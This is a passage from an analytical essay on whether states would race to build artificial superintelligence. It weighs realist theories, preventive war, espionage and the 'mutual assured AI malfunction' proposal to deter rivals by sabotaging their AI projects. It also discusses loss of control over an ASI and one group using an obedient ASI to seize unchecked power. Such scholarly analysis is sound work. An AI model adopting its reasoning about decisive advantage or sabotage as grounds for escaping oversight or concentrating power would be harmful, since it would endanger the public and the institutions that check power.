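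Before the first nuclear test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. Katzke and Futerman concede that accepting such a risk could be rational for a state that wants only to survive. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally fatal, it builds. The danger of losing control is therefore not always enough to make racing irrational, and it counts most heavily against racing when one side's restraint would make the other less likely to build.

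### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's answer works only if the lead lasts. Katzke and Futerman doubt it would, because a rival could close much of the gap at little cost by stealing a trained model. Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and Brundage cites RAND experts who think leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state attackers. Stricter security would help, but it would also slow the work, deter some of the best researchers, and concentrate the project in fewer places, where it would be easier to attack.

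Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. This weakens the case for racing more than the internal critique does, because it challenges the premise that coming first would be decisive. If a rival could copy the winning system within months, the winner would gain neither lasting dominance nor much time to work on safety, and coming second would be more tolerable.

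If security held instead and the American lead grew, the United States would have time to work on alignment, but a lead large enough for that would also frighten China and give it more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman present this as a dilemma in which the rival keeps up if spying works and may turn to force if it fails.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum return to Aschenbrenner's plan and object that he never makes clear how it would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They doubt the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it seeks global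 dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

A state may be able to get some of the benefit of a lead without having one. No government gains if its rival loses control of an ASI, so each has an interest in sharing any solution it finds to the alignment problem. Rendall and his co-authors cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably might also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. Still, even a country determined to win would be safer if its competitors knew how to control the AI they built.

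### Who would control the system?

Suppose a state wins the race, avoids a war and builds an ASI that follows instructions. Katzke and Futerman then ask who would control it. If the ASI could defeat foreign armies, it could presumably defeat opposition at home, so whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Today the leader of a coup needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an illegal order. An ASI would offer the same protection only if it followed some principle that overrode its operators' instructions. Choosing that principle is a political and legal problem as well as a technical one, and a fast, secret project would have little chance to consult anyone about it.

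Fearon makes a similar point while arguing against loose speculation. He writes that if we imagine an AI with any power that physics permits, it would not make much sense to race for it, because no safeguards would be strong enough to trust even one's own leaders with it. He thinks this shows that the discussion should start from what AI probably cannot do. But anyone who believes AI could have such powers has reason to fear an American ASI as well as a Chinese one.

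The danger of concentrated power fits awkwardly with defensive realism, which treats a state as a single actor that wants to survive. The United States could lose its democracy and remain a very secure state. Concentrated power therefore counts as a threat to security only if a country's survival includes the survival of its constitution. Most American advocates of racing say they want to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, so the argument works well against them. Its implications are less clear for China's leaders, who might fear that a rival faction would seize the system or might welcome a tighter grip on the country. Both governments have reason to fear war and loss of control, but they may not both have reason to fear concentrated power.

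### Would a rival attack?

Katzke and Futerman's critique relies mainly on the risk of war, because a war could come before anyone had built an ASI. They argue that if ASI would break nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. The rival would have to launch a preventive attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer defend itself. Full-scale nuclear war would be as bad for the rival as submission, but a limited attack by cyber or conventional means might stay limited. They think these non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, since the attacker could hope to avoid a nuclear reply. They add that advocates of racing give China grounds for alarm by writing openly about military superiority.

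In their view, a racer can avoid a significant risk of great-power war only if its rival does not know what ASI could do, is deceived about the racer's progress, or thinks it can win.

They reject the possibility of an unaware rival because such a rival would not be racing, and the United States would then have no reason to race either. This is a little hasty, because an advocate of racing could reply that China may become aware later and that the United States should use the time before it does. But a very large American project would probably be what alerted China.

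Deception looks difficult because an ASI project would leave many traces, including construction sites, electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise argue that satellites could easily see a hypothetical American compound in the desert, and that a large fraction of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. But a government may know that a project exists without knowing how close it is to success. It might then wait too long, or attack a project that was years from producing anything dangerous.

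The remaining possibility is a contest so close that the rival prefers to keep racing. Nobody could then slow down without risking falling behind, and Aschenbrenner's margin for safety would disappear.

Katzke and Futerman's list is incomplete. A rival might also hold back because it feared retaliation or thought an attack would fail. These are the usual reasons states do not attack nuclear powers, and most scepticism about preventive war concerns one or the other.

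In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. They are among the researchers who doubt that the race would end in an attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, the lesson of their work is that the danger depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also concluded that mutual sabotage of AI projects probably would not work.

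*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both pairs and adds its own reasons for doubt. ASI is still only theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme. Attacking data centres would mean striking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing doing that.

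The doubts about retaliation and feasibility are more damaging to the critique than the doubt about whether governments take ASI seriously, because they apply to well-informed governments too. A Chinese leader certain that American ASI would be decisive would still have to ask whether an attack would delay it long enough to justify the risk of nuclear war. Governments that regard ASI as science fiction will not fight over it, but Katzke and Futerman are asking about governments that take it seriously, as the argument for racing requires.

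History offers some support to each side. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite both cases to show how far fear of a rising rival can push people. But the United States carried out neither attack, even though its rivals were about to acquire the most powerful weapon in existence and China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, however, and Rendall and his co-authors think a government might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage. They expect the danger to be greatest if a rival's leading systems are visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

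Katzke and Futerman also cite strategy games in which players simulated a race to transformative AI. Players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. The result shows that the reasoning comes naturally to people once they accept the premises. It is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players didn't face the consequences of a real war.

A race could lead to war without a decision to bomb data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. If both governments thought that the next few years of chip supply would decide which of them would be permanently secure, a crisis over the island would be harder to settle. Katzke and Futerman therefore have good reason to say that belief in a decisive advantage raises the risk of war. They have not shown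 that an attack would be likely, and the risk probably stays low until one side appears close to success.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same fear and bases a theory of deterrence on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe states as competing for security rather than dominance, much as defensive realists assume. A rival's very powerful AI would endanger other states' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those states would have reason to disable the project whichever outcome they expected. If every government knew this, none would openly bid for dominance, because it would expect others to disable its project before it succeeded. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being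 destroyed in return.

They believe this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. The possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open sabotage and finally physical attacks on data centres, though they think such attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think a racer could not easily protect itself. Burying its data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get at the project.

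They reject a Manhattan Project for the same reason as Katzke and Futerman. In their diagram of what might follow from one, the United States crushes China in one branch, and the others end in escalation, American defeat or human extinction. But they also reject a voluntary moratorium, which Katzke and Futerman would like better. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would prohibit, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work. They want states to rely on threats until those states have built better ways to check on one another.

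The threats can produce stability only if each government can detect a bid for dominance and distinguish it from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Each government must also believe that its rivals are able and willing to respond, and it must recognise sabotage as a limited act rather than the start of a war. It also has to believe that its rivals will leave its AI industry alone if it holds back, since otherwise it gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

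Several of their proposals aim to create these conditions. Governments would make clear in advance how they might escalate and would accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site complied. They would also place large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill large numbers of people, and would agree not to fortify the sites. This last proposal is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. A security-seeking state could accept the same bargain over AI if it believed its rival was equally exposed.

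Critics doubt that the conditions for deterrence can be met. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in April 2025, that the proposal would have to change to meet them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher who had earlier criticised the idea with two RAND colleagues, lists three faults. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Neither is likely to have intelligence about the other's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. And there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

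Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) has a less clear trigger for retaliation than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack, and everyone can tell when a city has been destroyed. Under MAIM, a state threatens to respond to research that may later produce something dangerous, so it has to decide how much progress to tolerate. If it sets the threshold low, it will threaten projects that were never bids for dominance. If it sets the threshold high, a fast intelligence explosion could be over before it decides what to do. A racer that expected its rival to hesitate would have reason to hurry past the dangerous stage, which the threat was supposed to prevent.

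Covert sabotage carries less risk of war because the victim may not know what happened, but for the same reason it deters less. A government that blames a failed project on bad luck has not learned that rivals will stop it, and may try again. Sabotage that is open enough to deter is more likely to start a war. Secrecy also makes it harder for the victim to deter further attacks. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues note that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify.

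Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a partial defence. Sabotage can work by making a project fail, even if it deters nobody, and it need not reach hundreds of sites if the most advanced work takes place at a few very large ones. Their plan would therefore work better the more concentrated that work is. Rendall and his co-authors expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build ASI on widely available hardware. If they are right, the threat of sabotage might delay a race for some years but could not prevent one indefinitely.

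### What defenders of racing can reply

One reply is that the racer could deter a preventive attack the way it deters any other attack. In the same collection, Mueller groups the available measures into three kinds: protecting or concealing facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival reassurance and rewards such as shared technology. These measures would probably reduce the danger. But protection and concealment may look to the rival like preparations for a breakaway, and a state that sincerely offered to share ASI would have given up much of what it was racing for.

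Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments cannot judge one another's capabilities or intentions, and that a slow approach would prolong it. Moving faster would give leaders earlier access to systems that could help them foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her argument gives little support to a secret national project, because she assumes that governments and leading companies can observe one another's progress, and she wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages everyone to cut corners.

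Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for advanced AI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. They recommend making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Resilience might not be enough if ASI would be decisive, but otherwise the strategy offers much of the security that racers want at less risk of provoking a war.

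Katzke and Futerman have most trouble with the reply that no single government can choose mutual restraint. If China will build ASI in any case, the United States faces the dangers of a race whether or not it takes part, and staying out adds the danger of coming second. Rendall and his co-authors answer that China is not obviously racing and might start if it thought America was. They also point out that entering a race doesn't guarantee winning it. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that once leaders on both sides understand how dangerous a race is, neither has a reason to build ASI while it trusts the other to refrain, and that even imperfect verification could sustain that trust. This works if both sides mainly want to be safe, but a government that wanted to dominate might understand the dangers just as well and still see a rival's restraint as its chance to win.

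## The view that states compete for dominance

Katzke and Futerman exclude states that want to dominate from their model. They say advocates of racing favor it to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, "not out of a pursuit of expansion or hegemony". Critics who think this understates states' ambitions make two different claims, which people often confuse. One, offensive realism, is that states seek survival and that dominance is the best way to secure it. The other is that some states want dominance for its own sake.

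A state that wants dominance only for safety should give up the AI race if it becomes convinced that the race is more dangerous than its rival, but a state with a hegemonic motive may understand the danger equally well and accept it.

### From survival to dominance

Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He derives it from the five assumptions given earlier: anarchy, some capacity to attack, uncertainty about intentions, the goal of survival, and rationality. The first three together make states fear each other. A neighbour has weapons that could do great harm, it may intend to use them, and nobody will come to the rescue if it does, so a state has to provide for its own safety. Its safety depends on its power relative to its rivals', since ten new divisions bring little protection if the neighbour adds twenty. It therefore looks for chances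 to gain at their expense, and because it is rational, it takes them when it expects to gain more than it loses. A state is safest as the only great power in the system. Mearsheimer concludes that only "a misguided state" would pass up a chance of hegemony because it thought it already had enough power.

Mearsheimer doesn't think any state can dominate the whole world, because armies struggle to attack across oceans and rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The realistic goal is to dominate one's own region. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Joshua Byun, who has written a forthcoming book with Mearsheimer, defined a regional hegemon as a great power that could easily defeat any plausible combination of its neighbours in a conventional war. By this definition, the United States is the only regional hegemon in modern history. Byun said that in any given year it has been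 far less likely than other great powers to fight a war in its home region. This is some evidence that hegemony brings safety, though the United States also has an ocean on either side and might have been safe with less power.

Mearsheimer judges hegemony by conventional strength. In the same talk he said that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence but have little offensive use, so a China that dominated East Asia would be a hegemon even if North Korea, South Korea and Japan all had nuclear weapons. His theory therefore gives states a reason to compete over AI even if Fearon is right that no AI will break nuclear deterrence. An advantage in drones, surveillance or logistics could help one state dominate its region while every nuclear deterrent stayed intact.

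### What a rival may want later

Mearsheimer's argument depends most on his third assumption, that states can never be certain of each other's intentions. If a government could know that its rival would remain peaceful for the next fifty years, extra power would not make it safer, and the other four assumptions would give it no reason to expand. The argument does not require every rival to be hostile, since a friendly government may leave a large army to an unfriendly successor. The costly signals that Glaser relies on can help a state estimate what a rival wants now, but they are much less useful for predicting what it will want in twenty years.

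In 2026, an audience member asked Mearsheimer why two regional hegemons would not simply agree to stay out of each other's regions. She argued that the deal would have only two parties, each could monitor the other, both would expect to be neighbours for a long time, and a single violation would do little damage. Mearsheimer answered that great powers hardly ever cooperate, and that each would gain by moving first because the competition would then take place in the other's region. She replied that the victim could retaliate in kind until both saw that they were better off leaving each other alone. Mearsheimer thought the victim would by then be busy defending itself at home.

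"Hardly ever" is too strong, since the superpowers kept their treaty limiting missile defences for thirty years during an intense rivalry. But the questioner's argument depends on the victim surviving the first violation, and a state whose rival secretly built ASI might not survive it. Mearsheimer's reasoning is therefore stronger for ASI than for the regional rivalry he was discussing, unless each side could detect a violation early enough to respond.

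Snyder found a problem in how the theory uses uncertainty. If Mearsheimer is right that every great power is looking for chances to expand, states do know what their rivals intend. Their fears are justified, so they don't face a security dilemma in the usual sense, where states that would be content with what they have alarm one another. An offensive realist could correctly answer that states still don't know when a rival will move or how much it will risk, but could then no longer claim that uncertainty alone makes harmless states dangerous.

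### Why bids for dominance usually fail

Defensive realists reply that a bid for dominance tends to make a state less safe, because others arm or join forces against it. Mearsheimer's own history includes good examples. He lists four potential hegemons (Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union) and says the United States helped to put all four "on the scrap heap of history". His only example of a successful bid is the United States.

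He answers that coalitions form slowly, because each threatened state would like another to take on the burden of stopping the aggressor, which political scientists call buck-passing. A determined state may be able to exploit the delay. He also thinks it is a gamble to stop seeking power early, because nobody can say how much will be enough.

Mearsheimer also thinks that a regional hegemon has little to fear from coalitions. In his account, Britain understood throughout the nineteenth century that the United States was coming to dominate its hemisphere and tried to prevent it, but had no real allies there, and by the time of the American Civil War it was too late. The example supports him, but the United States had the advantages of weak neighbours and a population that kept growing through immigration. China, by contrast, has Japan and India nearby and the American military in its region.

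The disagreement is partly about odds, and a simple calculation makes it clearer. Suppose a government judges each policy by the country's chance of surviving the next fifty years. Let *s* be that chance if the country makes no bid for hegemony, *h* the chance if it makes a bid that succeeds, and *f* the chance if the bid fails. If *p* is the probability of success, a bid is worth making when

*p* > (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

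With hypothetical values of 90 per cent for *s*, 99 per cent for *h* and 50 per cent for *f*, the bid needs a chance of success above 82 per cent. Defensive realists think balancing keeps the real odds far below that. Mearsheimer can reply that *s* is lower than it looks, because a country that makes no bid may face a stronger rival later.

Most realists seem to side with defensive realists on the value of hegemony. Byun described a January 2024 workshop whose organisers asked 14 realist experts on American strategy how threatening a regional hegemon outside the Western Hemisphere would be. By his account, only he and Mearsheimer thought it would be very threatening. He also quoted a recent book in which Glaser argues that the American homeland would remain highly secure even if the United States ended its security commitments in East Asia.

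Mearsheimer's advice is less aggressive than his theory might suggest. He wants the United States to contain China but make almost no attempt to roll back the power China already has. In his theory, states are rational, so they avoid bids for power that will probably fail. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would favour preventing China from getting ahead rather than using AI to overthrow its government, at least while China could fight back.

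### Would ASI end balancing?

Balancing takes time because rivals have to notice the danger, build up their forces or agree on an alliance, and then deter or defeat the leader. A state with a decisive military advantage could, by definition, overcome all of these efforts. The main defensive realist argument against seeking dominance would then no longer hold, since no coalition could make that state regret its bid.

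In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby sets out the case, without necessarily endorsing it, that an intelligence explosion could begin once someone reaches AGI and that nobody would ever catch up. By contrast, Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity, which enable many other technologies, rather than to a specific weapon. He was writing mainly about narrow systems, each built for a limited range of tasks. If more advanced AI also spreads as those technologies did, balancing will work much as it always has.

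ASI could lower the odds of success that a state needs in the calculation above. Suppose the government expects its rival to build ASI if it holds back, and so puts its chance of survival without a bid at 60 per cent instead of 90. A bid then needs only slightly better than a 20 per cent chance of success. But winning brings safety only if the winner can control what it has built. If it has a 30 per cent chance of losing control, and that would be fatal, *h* falls from 99 to about 69 per cent and the bid needs odds of about 52 per cent. The figures are invented, but the effects would run in the same direction with other numbers. An offensive realist who cares about survival has as much reason as a defensive one to worry about loss of control.

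Opposition would also come earlier, since a state that expected to be helpless once its rival succeeded would have the most reason to act before then. Buck-passing would be less tempting in a race between two countries, because neither could wait for someone else to stop the other. Even Mearsheimer expects threatened states to balance against a potential hegemon, though reluctantly. ASI would therefore weaken the warning that other states will bring down a dominant state, but strengthen the warning that they will try to stop it from becoming dominant.

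Bargaining theorists also object to offensive realism because fighting destroys things both sides value. If one state has 70 per cent of the power and the other 30, both should prefer dividing what they want in roughly those proportions to fighting over it. ASI makes such bargains harder to keep, because a state that expected its rival to have all the power next year could not rely on the share the rival promised today.

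### From anarchy to hierarchy

In 2019, Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to these questions in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. He starts from the many calls for AI to serve all of humanity, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's benefit. But he considers it highly likely that AI will be used in war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites him for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage from ASI could turn anarchy into hierarchy. The other states would then be under the authority of a state that had its own interests and that they had no say in choosing.

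This possibility raises a problem for what Mearsheimer has said about AI. In an October 2024 interview for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong*, Liu, Zhao and Yang (2024) asked him whether AI could change the "tragedy of great power politics". He thought it could not: "As long as you don't have a higher authority, AI doesn't matter." In his view, states compete because they have no "night watchman" to protect them, and AI does not provide one. It might change how they compete, as nuclear weapons did, but nuclear weapons did not end the rivalry.

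If AI only makes armies stronger, it is comparable to nuclear weapons, which several states acquired without any of them coming to rule the others. But if only one state had an ASI, and nobody could resist it, that state could become the higher authority that Mearsheimer says is missing. His argument shows that states would keep competing over AI as long as anarchy lasts, but it gives no reason to rule out AI bringing anarchy to an end.

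His later forecasts suggest that he does not expect this. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, looks ahead fifty years. According to a summary in India's World, he expects the United States, China and Russia to remain the three great powers, with China still behind the United States in 2076. His reasons include China's shrinking and ageing population and America's ability to attract immigrants. When a questioner at the 2026 talk raised technology as a source of power, he treated it as part of wealth, which together with population is the basis of military strength. This is reasonable for a technology that spreads gradually. But AI workers that a state could copy at will would make the size of its human population matter much less, and if ASI gave any state a decisive advantage, there would no longer be three great powers.

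Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, makes the more practical complaint that Mearsheimer's theory uses the need to survive to set limits on what states can do, but offers policymakers little guidance on how to deal with the consequences. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that competition will continue but gives governments little help in making it less dangerous. Mearsheimer hopes that American and Chinese leaders will "act smartly" and settle their crises by diplomacy, but that hope doesn't come from his theory.

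### Dominance as an end

Hegemonic motives, such as status, wealth or ideology, have little to do with fear. Snyder criticised Mearsheimer for neglecting such motives, including ideology and national unification. Yet in the interview with Liu and colleagues, Mearsheimer himself called Taiwan "sacred territory" for China and strategically important for the United States. Two governments can therefore compete over the same place for different reasons, and in this case a promise of safety would satisfy only the United States.

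Status depends on rank, so a government that cares about it may count a tie as a loss even if the tie leaves it safe. But a government can gain status without threatening anyone. The United States gained prestige by landing people on the Moon, and the landing itself harmed nobody. A government that wanted to be first for prestige might be content with a celebrated scientific breakthrough and have no interest in disarming its rivals.

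Economic gain can be a strong motive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade if development continues without an agreement to slow down. A government might race for that gain even if it did not fear its rival. A government with this motive would have less reason to insist on exclusive control, since one country's medicines or cheaper energy do not make another country poorer. But Byun counts prosperity as a vital interest mainly because military power depends on it, and he expects rival hegemons to try to weaken each other's economies. A state that restricts its rival's trade may be protecting its safety, its profits, or both.

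Ideology gives a state a reason to care how others govern themselves. Byun's definition of survival includes the autonomy of a country's internal political order, so a democracy that defends itself against foreign subversion is seeking security. Using its power to make other countries democratic goes beyond security, unless it believes it can be safe only among democracies. Many governments have believed something similar about their own systems, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell whether a state is seeking security or something more.

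The best-documented example in Mearsheimer's work is the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. If he is right, the most powerful state in the world let ideology override its security. He argues that the United States was powerful enough to pursue what he calls liberal hegemony, an attempt to spread liberal democracy, open the world economy and build international institutions. It helped China grow rich because it expected China to become a liberal democracy. Mearsheimer opposed this at the time because he thought a rich China would become a military rival.

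Fear may explain why a state enters the race for ASI. But his account implies that if the state won a decisive advantage, its other motives would have more influence over what it did, because it would have no rivals left to fear. A government that raced purely for security could leave its successors with the means to remake the world according to their beliefs. Its rivals would have reason to worry about this even if they believed its current leaders were sincere.

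Power-seeking states may also gain influence even if they are rare. Rendall and his co-authors argue that the most powerful AI systems will probably be built for states that want to expand their influence, and that states that don't prioritize power will tend to lose ground to those that do. Balancing should counteract this, since the most ambitious states also make the most enemies. If ASI weakened balancing, those states would be less constrained.

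### Superiority for the sake of safety

Defensive aims can be hard to separate from aims of dominance. For example, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no serious rival.

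On a defensive reading, the coalition seeks superiority because autocracies might otherwise use advanced AI to conquer or coerce free countries. This may be a sincere account of how the coalition would use its strength. But the essay advocates a lasting advantage, not just parity. A security seeker in Waltz's sense would be satisfied with enough strength to resist an attack. An offensive realist would say that only superiority is enough, though Mearsheimer would not expect a coalition to stay united forever. Someone who wanted democracy to prevail everywhere could support the same policy without being motivated by fear.

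Talk of superiority already alarms rivals, and invoking 1991 makes this worse. The Soviet Communist Party lost its state that year, so a Chinese official could easily read a permanent 1991 as a plan to end Communist rule in China. The official could also cite Mearsheimer's account of what the United States did after 1991. Official American language about AI "dominance" is ambiguous in the same way, because the word can describe a means or an end.

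In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier and for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Someone who wanted superiority above all else would have little reason to ask for this while American companies were ahead. But the change of emphasis does not show which motive was behind his earlier essay, since a person who once thought superiority was the safest course may have become more worried about the technology.

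### How the motives would show

The table below shows how a rational, well-informed state would act on each motive. Like the earlier predictions, the first row assumes that the state's nuclear deterrent can survive.

| What the state wants | When it leads | When it trails | When offered a verifiable limit | When its rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, which it thinks moderate power can provide | Stops extending its military lead once it is secure | Catches up to rough parity | Accepts if it could detect cheating in time to respond | Slows down too, in steps it can reverse |
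| Safety, which it thinks only dominance can provide | Extends its lead unless the race itself becomes the greater danger | Catches up and tries to overtake | Accepts a limit that preserves its lead, or one that averts a greater danger to itself | Uses the opportunity to pull further ahead, unless that is too dangerous |
| Dominance for its own sake | Extends its lead and uses it to win status, wealth or influence over how others govern | Catches up and tries to overtake | Rejects lasting parity, even at some risk to its survival | Uses the opportunity to pull further ahead, and accepts more danger to do so |

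A trailing state's efforts to catch up reveal little about whether it wants security or dominance. A trailing state with either motive may also accept a limit that holds back the leader, because the limit gives it time. The leader's choices reveal more, particularly when its rival has verifiably slowed down. A leader that keeps racing then is probably not the security seeker that defensive realists describe, unless it expects its rival to resume or is worried about another one.

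The last two rows are much harder to distinguish, as Byun and Mearsheimer's reading of Nazi Germany shows. They cite a German naval document of July 1940 warning that Britain might one day seek American support even if it had accepted German supremacy in Europe. They infer that Germany plotted against the United States partly because it could not have relied on any American promise to leave a German-dominated Europe alone. Offensive realism predicts this reasoning. But the German government also had an ideology of conquest, and its fear of losing an empire doesn't explain why it wanted one.

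A better test is how states respond to evidence of danger. If both governments became convinced that racing was more likely to destroy them than to protect them, a state that sought dominance only for safety should stop and want its rival to stop too. A state that sought status or the victory of its political system might keep racing, as governments have sometimes kept fighting wars they could have ended on tolerable terms. A single state may also have mixed motives. Its generals may want safety while its companies want profit and its president wants to be first, so an offer that satisfied the generals might not satisfy the others.

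## The view that states misjudge

A government that wants only to be safe may still race for ASI because it misjudges its rival, the technology or its own chances. Similar mistakes may keep it from racing when it has good reason to. Either way, anyone who assumes the government reasons soundly will predict its behavior wrongly, even if they are right about what it wants.

### What counts as a rational state

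Waltz did not need to assume that states are rational, because he relied partly on selection. In *Theory of International Politics* he compares states to firms in a market. Economists can predict that most surviving firms will be efficient even if few owners are clever, since inefficient firms go bankrupt and the others copy the profitable ones. Likewise, states that handle danger badly suffer for it, and others imitate the states that do well.

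Selection takes many trials, though, and the losers have to disappear or learn. Waltz himself noted that few states die, whereas many firms do, so a badly governed great power can go on making mistakes for decades. With ASI there might be only one trial, because if the first state to build it gained a decisive advantage or lost control of it, the others might have no chance to learn from the result. Anyone predicting a race for ASI therefore has to say how leaders will reason beforehand.

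Mearsheimer assumed in 2001 that states are rational, and he and Sebastian Rosato defined rationality in *How States Think* (2023). They call a policy rational if it rests on a credible theory and results from real deliberation. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, consistent logic and substantial evidence behind it. Real deliberation means that policymakers debate the options freely and someone with authority then decides. Mearsheimer and Rosato reject the more common view that a rational state estimates the probability and value of each outcome, because leaders seldom have the information to do so. They also refuse to judge a policy by its results, since a sensible policy can fail through bad luck. By their test, most of the decisions they examine were rational, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. Their exceptions include the American-backed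 landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The main criticism is that this definition is too broad. Mearsheimer and Rosato accept many theories as credible, including versions of realism and liberalism that recommend opposite policies, so almost any competently defended policy can meet it. They also pay little attention to how well leaders judged the facts. A government can debate freely and apply a credible theory but still be badly wrong about the enemy's army. In August 1941, for example, Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff, noted that he had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

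The definition would count an American government as rational whether it raced to build AI on offensive realist grounds or held back on defensive realist ones. This may be a fair way to judge whether officials took care, but we can't use it to predict what they will do. The definition may also be too strict in one respect, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so a theory of one would struggle to meet the demand for evidence. The definition used so far, on which a state weighs the likely results of its options, is more useful here because it lets us ask where the weighing goes wrong.

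### Seeing a plan behind everything

Two years before his article on the security dilemma, Jervis published *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a study of how leaders misread one another. One common error is to see a rival as more unified than it is. Leaders know about the quarrels, accidents and compromises inside their own government, but they mostly see only a foreign government's final actions, so they tend to conclude that somebody planned them.

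Governments tend to think that hostile acts are aimed at them and that friendly ones are the result of their own efforts. If they know they mean no harm, they assume the rival knows it too. When the rival arms anyway, they take this as a sign of aggression because they can't imagine that it fears them. New evidence does little to correct this view because people fit it to what they already believe. A suspicious government can interpret a concession as a sign of weakness or as a trick.

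AI gives states many chances to make this error. An official in Beijing could read a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, the essays of company executives and the president's slogans, and conclude that the United States has a single plan for dominance. Yet the American government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The official might still see the sales as a scheme to keep China dependent on American chips. Americans can make the same mistake if they assume that every Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI is carrying out the Communist Party's strategy.

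Such suspicion can remove most of a costly signal's effect. In the earlier calculation, B's gesture raised A's estimate that B was a security seeker from 40 per cent to about 73, because A thought a greedy state would make the same gesture with a probability of only 0.2. Suppose A wrongly puts that probability at 0.6 because it suspects every state of cunning. Its estimate then rises only to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 47 per cent. A would still defect in the trust dilemma, even though B had made a real sacrifice.

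Jervis thought that leaders could be too trusting as well as too suspicious. He contrasted the spiral of mutual fear with cases where a government mistook an aggressor for a state with limited grievances, as Britain did with Germany in the 1930s. A government that worried only about the spiral would be easy to exploit.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

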